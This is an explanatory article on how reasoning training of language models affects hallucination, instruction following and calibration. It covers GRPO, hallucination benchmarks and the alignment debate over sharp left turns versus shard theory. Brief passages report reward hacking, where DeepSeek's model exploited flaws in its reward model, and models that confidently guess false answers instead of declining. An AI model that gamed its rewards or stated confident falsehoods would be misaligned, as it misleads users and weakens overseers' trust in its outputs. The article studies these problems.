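# How training AI models to reason can harm factual accuracy, instruction following and short tasks

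## How reasoning models are trained, and two views of what they learn

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text in which it works toward a result, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made such models widely known. The training concentrates on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and has produced very large gains on them. Results elsewhere are mixed. Some researchers report that reasoning models state more falsehoods than the models they were trained from, follow instructions about the form of an answer less reliably, or get easy questions wrong after long deliberation. Others have tested similar models and found no loss, or a gain. These conflicting findings bear on whether the training builds a general problem solver or a set of habits suited to particular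 kinds of task.

### From text prediction to checked answers

Every reasoning model begins with pretraining, in which an optimiser adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters, called weights, until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. The model learns most of its facts at this stage. Many developers then add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected material. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes training its larger model on 65.4 billion tokens of code repositories, build logs and records of software agents at work before the stages below.

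Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still learns to predict text, but the text now pairs prompts with worked answers for it to imitate. For a reasoning model, those answers include the long chain of thought. When a stronger model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a score called the reward determines which of them become more likely in future. Previously, the score came from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a verification function, a program that returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning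 with Large Language Models*, describe such a reward as "objective, usually binary, and outcome-based". In a practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment against a program.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried leaving out the imitation stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. It also did poorly at writing and open-domain questions, which the paper attributes to the narrow focus of the training. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought, ran RLVR, fine-tuned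 again on a mixture that included writing and other non-reasoning tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined checked answers with preference rewards. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning has since become the dominant recipe. But the tasks have broadened, so "trained on mathematics" fits laboratory experiments and the early models better than the products of late 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, for example, describes reinforcement learning on competitive programming and on searches through company filings, preference training, and a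 last stage that distils several specialised teacher models into one.

### One update on one problem

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of all two-digit multiples of seven, which is 728. The model samples 16 separate answers, each with its own chain of thought, up to 32,768 tokens long. A program reads the final number in each and compares it with 728. Say that four match. Those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. (DeepSeek added a smaller matter, a reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, which this example leaves aside.) GRPO then turns each reward *r* into an advantage *A*, the distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

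*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The optimiser adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the four correct answers more probable and those in the twelve wrong answers less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too much at once, and a penalty grows as the model's outputs drift from those of a reference copy. Each training step used 32 problems, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

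Only a reward's distance from the group average counts. If the model always or never solves a problem, all sixteen rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing, which Verma discusses as "advantage collapse". The model therefore learns from problems that it sometimes gets right. If fifteen answers are right and one is wrong, for example, the wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87.

Anything else a user might care about affects this calculation only if it changes the final number. One of the four correct answers might say in passing that seven is the largest prime below twenty, or count twelve multiples and then correctly add up all thirteen. The false sentence gets the same +1.73 as the sentences around it, because all tokens in an answer share one reward, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. RLVR still indirectly favours truth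 in every claim that the result depends on, because a false step in a derivation usually leads to a wrong result. This doesn't apply to idle remarks, or to plain questions of fact if the training contains none. The year of a minor composer's death, for example, has no derivation in which an error would show.

Style, too, affects the reward only if developers check for it. R1-Zero mixed languages without losing any reward, and when DeepSeek later rewarded the share of words in the target language, performance fell slightly. A user's request for a one-line reply would also need its own check. Developers can write such checks, and *Tulu 3* applied RLVR to instructions with checkable constraints as well as to mathematics. Developers can also use a process reward model, a network that grades each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks, again because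 it feared reward hacking.

The penalty for drifting from the reference copy is therefore the only term that preserves unrewarded behaviour. This penalty was weak in R1-Zero's training. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the latest model replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the penalty came to limit drift from a recent version of the model rather than from the original.

### Negative transfer and three comparisons

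Training on one kind of task can thus change performance on another without anyone intending it. When the change is a loss, researchers speak of negative transfer. The idea is older than language models: Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace it in machine learning to a 2005 experiment in which data from an auxiliary task hurt performance on the main one when the two were too dissimilar. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave the term a formal definition. Let *A* be a learning algorithm, *S* the data from the source task, *T* the data from the target task, and *R* the expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

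*R*(*A*(*S*, *T*)) > *R*(*A*(∅, *T*))

In words, the same algorithm does worse on the target with the source data than without it. The algorithm has to stay fixed because otherwise the extra error might come from changing it and not from the data.

For reasoning models, the source is typically mathematics and the target might be trivia or formatting. The closest equivalent to the right-hand side is the score of the base model, which here means the model before the training under study. *Vero* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, uses the term in this sense when reinforcement learning on one category of task lowers scores on others. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, a loss on something the model learned earlier, from rigidity, a reduced capacity to learn something later. Testing a model before and after training can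 detect forgetting but not rigidity.

Released models seldom satisfy the strict definition. R1 differs from its base model by two rounds of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, so any of the four could explain a lower score on a test. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of false and unsupported statements by reasoning models, similarly calls for comparing a specified intervention under matched conditions. A loss after training may also be reversible. NVIDIA's mid-training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens damaged its model's handling of texts four times as long, but a short further stage of 9 billion tokens brought the score on a test of that skill from 33.5 back up to 81.0.

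The before-and-after comparison uses two versions of a model's weights. Many studies instead take one reasoning model and switch its thinking on or off, which many recent models allow through a thinking mode. Others leave thinking on and vary its length, by capping the reasoning tokens or pushing the model to continue. This changes the test-time compute, the computation used while answering. People often cite all three kinds of study as evidence about "reasoning", but the results of one kind do not carry over to another.

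Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model answers 60 of 100 trivia questions correctly. After reasoning training, it answers 50 correctly with thinking off and 55 with thinking on. Training lowered the score by 10, and thinking then raised it by 5. Someone who saw only the two scores after training would recommend reasoning for trivia, while someone who compared only the base model's score with the score with thinking on might blame the chain of thought for a drop that it partly reversed. Switching thinking off does not restore the base model, because the model still uses the weights that training changed.

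Accuracy could rise over the first few hundred tokens of reasoning and fall over the next ten thousand, so that thinking beats not thinking but long thinking does worse than short. A correlation between long chains of thought and wrong answers is weak evidence on whether length causes errors, since a model may write more on questions it finds hard. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to give the same model the same questions and control how long it reasons. Even then, the result applies only to that model as trained, and doesn't show whether training raised or lowered its accuracy across all lengths.

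### An engine or a bundle of habits

Researchers disagree about what a model learns over thousands of updates, including whether RLVR adds any ability at all. In a survey, Hu and colleagues review work by Yue and colleagues which found that RLVR makes a single answer more likely to be right, but that the base model catches up if it is allowed many attempts. This suggests that the training only brings out abilities the model already had. In other experiments covered by the survey, however, trained models found solutions that the base model never produced. Hu and colleagues reconcile these findings by proposing that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities when fine-tuning has first taught it the elementary skills.

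Whether the ability is general is a separate question from whether it is new, and the main positions on it predate reasoning models. One position, which might be called the general-engine reading, is that training on hard problems tends to build a single problem-solving ability that can serve any goal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a well-known statement of this idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that many different training scenarios teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every fact about adding up apples. He concludes that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", into which a system slides if training pushes it far enough. In his view, what the system uses those capabilities for is a "free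 parameter", and no similar well draws its goals toward the ones its developers intended.

Soares draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection rewarded only reproductive success, yet it produced brains that can design rockets. Those brains also invented condoms, which work against the reproductive success they were selected for. Soares expects AI to reach a similar point, the "sharp left turn", when its capabilities extend far beyond the training environment but the good behaviour instilled in training does not. His forecast is about systems that can master fields like physics and bioengineering, and it doesn't imply that a language model trained on competition problems already has capabilities this general.

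John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offers a mechanism in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan for it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning it can be given a different goal. Planning breaks problems into smaller ones (a route from Los Angeles to Seattle needs a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento), and a system that uses one procedure for every subproblem is simpler than one with a separate procedure for each. Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions because they constrain fewer parameters, so more parameter settings produce them. A system trained on varied enough problems should therefore learn a few general components. In his account, the system can also use heuristics, but these depend far more on the environment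 than on the goal. For example, a person short of time does well to fix a time slot first, whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the shops.

The compactness step is the most open to doubt. Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that ordinary training favours small weights rather than short programs, and that if compactness governed the outcome, it should be possible to shrink a large model to a tenth of its parameters without much loss. Vendrov still found the rest of the argument persuasive enough to think internal search more likely than before. A commenter on Soares's essay granted that accurate thinking has a common structure, and that coherent pursuit of goals has one too, but asked why a system should acquire both at about the same time.

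On the heuristics reading, training strengthens a collection of habits that are tied to particular kinds of situation and may carry their own preferences. Its nearest source is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. When a friend smiles at a joke, for example, the teller's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke, gain weight in similar situations later. In RLVR, an advantage of +1.73 similarly strengthens whatever computations produced the correct answer, in contexts that resemble the problem. The update doesn't distinguish methods from motives, so on this reading the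 model need not learn a general reasoning ability that is separate from its goals.

Pope (2023) also attacks the evolutionary analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Pope points out that animals in each generation go through many billions of learning steps within their lifetimes, but what they learn is lost when they die, while evolution only slightly shifts the balance of traits. Human capabilities rose sharply once culture let that learning accumulate. AI training never had this bottleneck, so on Pope's account there is no similar leap to come from removing it. If Pope is right, there is one less reason to expect sudden generality, but this would not show that trained networks consist of separate habits. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares Soares's claim that capabilities generalize farther than alignment with the opposite claim, and attributes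 part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision future systems will have.

The two views overlap because some habits are very broad. Hu and colleagues report a study by Gandhi and colleagues that identified four habits as the ones that let a model benefit from reinforcement learning: verifying, backtracking, setting sub-goals, and working backward from the desired result. A model ready to use all four on any problem would be hard to tell from one with a general reasoning ability. The difference is in when the habits switch on and whether they can be directed.

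### What to expect of a trivia question and a formatting rule

None of these writers discusses quiz questions or bullet points, so these predictions are inferences from their views. If a model trained with RLVR on mathematics alone is asked when a minor composer died, reasoning cannot produce a date that its weights do not hold. Even on the general-engine view, then, accuracy should improve only modestly. It should not get worse, because the model should treat recall like any other problem, testing a candidate date against related facts and noticing when the evidence is thin. On the heuristics view, the result depends on which habits the question triggers. The question may be so unlike a mathematics problem that little changes. Or, because it is short and has one definite answer, it may be similar enough to trigger habits of deriving a result and committing to it, even though the date cannot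 be derived.

The two views also differ on what happens if the same model is asked to reply in exactly two sentences without commas. The general-engine view suggests that the model will follow such instructions better after reasoning training, or at worst equally well, because a search that can be aimed at new goals can treat the rule as one more constraint. The heuristics view suggests that the rule will conflict with the model's habit of laying out steps, which training has rewarded many thousands of times without ever rewarding the model for following a comma rule. On this view, losses should be largest where a rule conflicts with rewarded habits, and adding format checks to training should fix formatting without helping much with trivia.

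A drop on the formatting test would not by itself show which view is right. Defenders of the general engine distinguish what a model can do from what it aims at, so they could answer that the model can still follow the rule but that training has aimed it at the final answer. If a plainer request or a little retraining made the model follow the rule again, that would support their answer over a real loss of skill, though a dormant habit might return just as fast. The heuristics view can explain any pattern of gains and losses after the fact if it assumes enough unnamed habits, so results support it only where it predicted beforehand which tasks would suffer. Wentworth's argument assumes varied problems, which mathematics alone hardly provides. If RLVR on mathematics failed to transfer to other tasks, that would be evidence against the idea that such training is enough to build the engine,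 but much weaker evidence against the idea that broader training would build it.

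## OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: more answers, more of them wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, along with a system card, a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. In the card, OpenAI (2025) compared the two with o1, its earlier reasoning model, on two sets of factual questions. PersonQA contains questions about people based on publicly available facts, and SimpleQA contains about four thousand questions with short answers. For each set, OpenAI reported accuracy and a hallucination rate, which it described only as "how often the model hallucinated".

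On PersonQA, o1 had an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16. o3 was more accurate, at 0.59, but its hallucination rate was about twice as high, at 0.33. o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, with an accuracy of 0.36 and a hallucination rate of 0.48. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and therefore makes more accurate claims and more false ones, but that finding the cause would take more research.

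The doubling made news. In a blog post titled *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, Simon Willison (2025) found the result interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how difficult the questions are or how strictly OpenAI graded the answers. The passage he quoted on 21 April covered only PersonQA. OpenAI's later text adds the SimpleQA results and the remark that the effect "appears minor" there.

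### Where the extra answers went

Interpreting "more claims" requires knowing the denominators of the accuracy and hallucination rates, which OpenAI does not define. The simplest reading is that both rates are shares of all questions, and that o1 left 37% of PersonQA questions unanswered, since its two rates add up to 0.63. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", but if both rates were shares of attempted answers, they should add up to about 1, because an attempt is normally either right or wrong. The SimpleQA results also fit the reading that both rates are shares of all questions. They add up to 1.00 for o3 and 0.99 for o4-mini, as they would for models that almost never decline to answer.

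| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On this reading, o1 answered 63 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o3 answered 92. Of the 29 extra answers, 12 were right and 17 wrong. Three in four of o1's answers were right, against about two in five of the extra ones. (These are net changes. o3 may also have missed some questions that o1 got right.)

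A second reading also passes the check. OpenAI may have calculated accuracy over all questions but the hallucination rate over attempted answers only. In that case, o1 attempted about 56 of every 100 questions and o3 about 88, with o3 giving about 12 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. OpenAI's description holds on both readings, but the second is slightly less favourable to o3.

We would expect this pattern if o3 answers at lower confidence than o1. A model that answers only when its confidence is high skips the harder questions, so any further questions it answers are more likely to go wrong. o3 may also have more factual knowledge than o1, which would explain some of its 12 extra correct answers, but the published figures can't separate the two effects. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives 31 for o1 and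 26 for o3, so o1 is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. o3 is better if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm, because it gives 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, and 12 divided by 17 is about 0.7.

Making more claims does not explain o4-mini's results well. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 21 more than o1, but got 11 fewer right and 32 more wrong. It evidently contained less information about the people in the questions, but did not decline more questions to compensate.

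On SimpleQA, o1 already answered 91 of every 100 questions, so o3 could add at most nine answers per 100. It added all nine, of which two were right and seven were wrong. OpenAI is correct that the effect is small on SimpleQA, but the extra answers were wrong even more often than on PersonQA.

### Two products, both of them reasoning models

We can't learn much about the effects of reasoning training by comparing o1 with o3, because both models had it. OpenAI trained the whole series with "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". The system card gives no results for o3's base model, or for o3 with its thinking switched off or limited to different lengths.

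OpenAI changed other things between the two releases. o3 can search the web, run Python and manipulate images during its chain of thought. The card leaves out the models' sizes and how their pretraining and fine-tuning differed, and any of these differences could change how much a model knows or how readily it answers. The o1 figures also come from the latest version of o1, which may not match the one OpenAI first released.

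Reinforcement learning is still a plausible cause, since a reward that gives nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance favours guessing. But o1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it left more than a third of the PersonQA questions unanswered. If the training encourages guessing, then either OpenAI trained o3 more intensively or something else kept o1 from guessing more often.

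In later tests by other researchers, o3's hallucination rate varied widely. On the hardest part of *HalluWorld* (2026), a controlled benchmark that presents small grid worlds as text, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate of any model, 15.5%, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.5 at 17.1%. On *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions that tend to provoke false answers, o3 was among the three worst models, with a factual hallucination rate above 80%. The most likely explanation is that a model can work out a grid world from its description but has to recall real-world facts from memory. The language also matters, and neither test compares o3 with its base model.

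### GPT-5 and access to the web

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and compared the hallucination rates of three of its reasoning versions with those of o3 and o4-mini. The comparison used three sets of prompts that call for longer factual texts: LongFact-Concepts, LongFact-Objects and FActScore. All five models could browse the web, and their average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%.

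Since o3 is one of the five, its rate on these tests was at most 5.7%, against 33% on PersonQA. The two figures measure different things, because tests of long texts usually count false claims as a share of all claims, many of which are easy, while PersonQA counts wrong answers to single questions. Browsing also lets a model look up facts that it would otherwise have to recall. GPT-5's low rates therefore do not show that OpenAI had fixed o3's tendency to guess. *HalluScore* provides better evidence of progress because it tested both models on the same Arabic questions. GPT-5 did best of all the models tested, with a factual hallucination rate of 25%.

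Web access helps less on harder tasks. *HalluHard* (2026) starts with 950 questions in law, research, medicine and programming and continues each over several turns, so an early mistake can carry over into later answers. A claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails a check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and more than 30% with it. The rate also varied significantly with reasoning effort, model capacity, the type of material and how far the conversation had gone, so a single hallucination rate for a model means very little without the task and settings.

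### A score that counts wrong answers against the model

Most tests of knowledge give a wrong answer and a refusal the same mark, zero. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, argued that this gives models, and the laboratories that train them, a reason to attempt every question. Its own benchmark began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries, and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. Let *R* be the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones, *P* the number that are partly right, and *D* the number of questions on which the model declines to answer. The three measures are then

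accuracy = *R* / (*R* + *W* + *P* + *D*)

net score = 100 × (*R* − *W*) / (*R* + *W* + *P* + *D*)

hallucination rate = *W* / (*W* + *P* + *D*)

The last of these differs from anything in OpenAI's card. Its denominator excludes the questions the model got right, so it measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one. A model that got 90% of all questions right could have a rate of 90% on this measure and be wrong on only 9% of all questions.

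This definition changes the order of the models on PersonQA. Across all questions, o4-mini has the highest share of wrong answers, at 48%, against 33% for o3 and 16% for o1. Among only the questions each model didn't get right, o3 has the highest share, at 80%, against 75% for o4-mini and 30% for o1. o4-mini is wrong more often overall because it has less of the required knowledge, but o3 is slightly more likely than o4-mini to answer when it lacks that knowledge.

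The hallucination rate is not a good measure of quality by itself, either. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that does not reason before answering, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leader, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis put Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate at 26% in one place and 28% in another. GPT-5's rate, at its high reasoning setting, was more than three times as high, which implies about 80% or higher. Larger models were generally more accurate but didn't always have better net scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of the Chinese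 model Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

Google's next two models show that a developer can change how often a model guesses while its accuracy stays almost the same. *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, from the technology news site The Decoder, reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as its predecessor's. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* then reported a drop of 38 percentage points for the next version. Artificial Analysis gave an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, and its later figures imply 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell from about 39% to about 22%. Both models reason before they answer, so Google achieved this drop without giving up reasoning.

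### The leading models in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the best net scores were far above zero. Version 1.1 also dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis keeps part of the question set private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that the results are not due to models having seen the published questions.

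Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Subtracting its net score from its accuracy shows that it gets 22% of all questions wrong. Dividing that by the 32% it does not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%.

For Carbon, the net score and the hallucination rate of 11% are enough to recover the rest. If *a* is the share of questions it gets right, the share it gets wrong is 0.11 × (1 − *a*), and so

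*a* − 0.11 × (1 − *a*) = 0.54

This gives *a* ≈ 0.59, with about 5% of questions answered wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a measured accuracy of 58%, and the difference is due to rounding in the published figures. The rows below for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, Google's release before Carbon, come from the same calculation, using rates from the same article.

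| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 4% |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 20 more right than Argon and 20 more wrong. Fable 5.1 is more useful to someone who can easily check its answers, while Argon suits someone who will act on an answer without checking it. The older set of questions had produced a similar near-tie. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 42, with 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43, with 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate. The exact rates depend on the questions. On version 1.1, Argon's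 hallucination rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, at 50%.

Anthropic's own releases show the same pattern as the move from o1 to o3, on a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the older questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. Fable 5.1's figures also include some answers from other Claude models, because Anthropic's system passes a request to one of them when a safety filter flags it. Those models wrote about 4% of the output across the company's wider set of tests. More guessing doesn't always cancel out a gain in knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than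 its predecessor's, but its score on the benchmark still improved by 7 points.

Newer models have since taken the top places on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, with Gemini 4 Neon third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). That article includes no AA-Omniscience results for these three models, so the October figures remain the best guide to how leading models handle questions they cannot answer.

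Carbon and Fable 5.1 are both reasoning models, and Artificial Analysis ran both at their highest available settings, so the fact that they were trained to reason can't explain why one is wrong about five times as often as the other. The cause could be how each company rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know, what else went into the fine-tuning, or how the model handles a doubtful answer at the end of its chain of thought. The scores show that a model trained to reason doesn't always have to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Reasoning training may still push models toward guessing, and some developers may then train the tendency back out. The scores can't rule this out because Artificial Analysis tests only finished products.

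## Factual questions put to twelve pairs of models

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, paired twelve released reasoning models with the models they came from, or with close relatives of those models. They tested each model on SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and on 17,944 easier questions from TriviaQA. They left out the Wikipedia excerpts that normally come with TriviaQA, so the models had to answer from memory. Qwen3-32B, one of the tested models, graded the answers.

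The table groups the pairs by how the developer trained the reasoning model. It gives accuracy in percent for the earlier model and then for the reasoning model. "Pretrained" means the earlier model had no further training, and "chat" means it was a finished assistant.

| Training | Earlier model | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
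| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking off (chat) | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-9B (chat) | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B (pretrained) | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL alone | MiMo-7B (pretrained) | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL alone | Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
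| RL alone | Qwen2.5-32B (pretrained) | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT alone | Qwen2.5-14B (pretrained) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT alone | Qwen2.5-32B (pretrained) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT alone | Llama-3.1-8B (pretrained) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT alone | Llama-3.3-70B (chat) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
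| SFT alone | Qwen3-14B (pretrained) | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four pairs trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. TriviaQA accuracy fell in all three pairs trained with reinforcement learning alone, and MiMo-7B lost about two thirds of its score. The average of the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points in all five pairs trained with fine-tuning alone, although two improved on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it.

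Some of the SimpleQA changes are too small to support any conclusion. GLM-4-32B's gain of 0.6 points is about one standard error, if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Every change on TriviaQA is at least twice its standard error.

### Loops, mismatched answers and confidence

To find out what was going wrong, Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B search the wrong answers of three reasoning models for two behaviours. In the first, flaw repetition, a model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea, sometimes until it runs out of room. When the researchers asked DeepMath-Zero what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear, it repeated one made-up speech over and over and never answered. The second behaviour is a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. A distilled Qwen model, asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning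 and then answered Fred Hager. (The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers showed flaw repetition and 4.3% showed a mismatch. The figures for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages of training, were 5.8% and 1.0%. A distilled Qwen model showed flaw repetition in 17.9% of its wrong answers but a mismatch in only 1.7%.

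These behaviours can't account for all of DeepMath-Zero's loss. It got 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, so the two behaviours together affected at most 0.656 × 19.0%, or about 12.5%, of all questions. Its accuracy fell by 20.1 points, so even if it would otherwise have got every affected question right, more than seven points of the loss must have another cause.

It is also odd to call an endless loop a hallucination, because the user gets no answer. The grading instructions separate wrong answers from questions not attempted, but the paper reports only accuracy, so the lost points could be false answers, refusals or loops, in unknown proportions.

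On average, DeepMath-Zero's weights moved about one fortieth as far from their starting values as Qwen3-14B's did, yet Qwen3-14B improved on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues use such comparisons to argue that the amount of change in the weights does not explain hallucination. A change this small seems more likely to have altered how DeepMath-Zero answers questions than to have erased a third of its trivia knowledge.

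Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives the same answer in eight runs out of ten, that answer should be right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

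ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total. The error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-32B, which had both stages. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. It rose only from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled Qwen 14B model, which ended up about as well calibrated as GLM-4-Z1-32B. The contrast between recipes is partly due to GLM-4-32B's high initial error.

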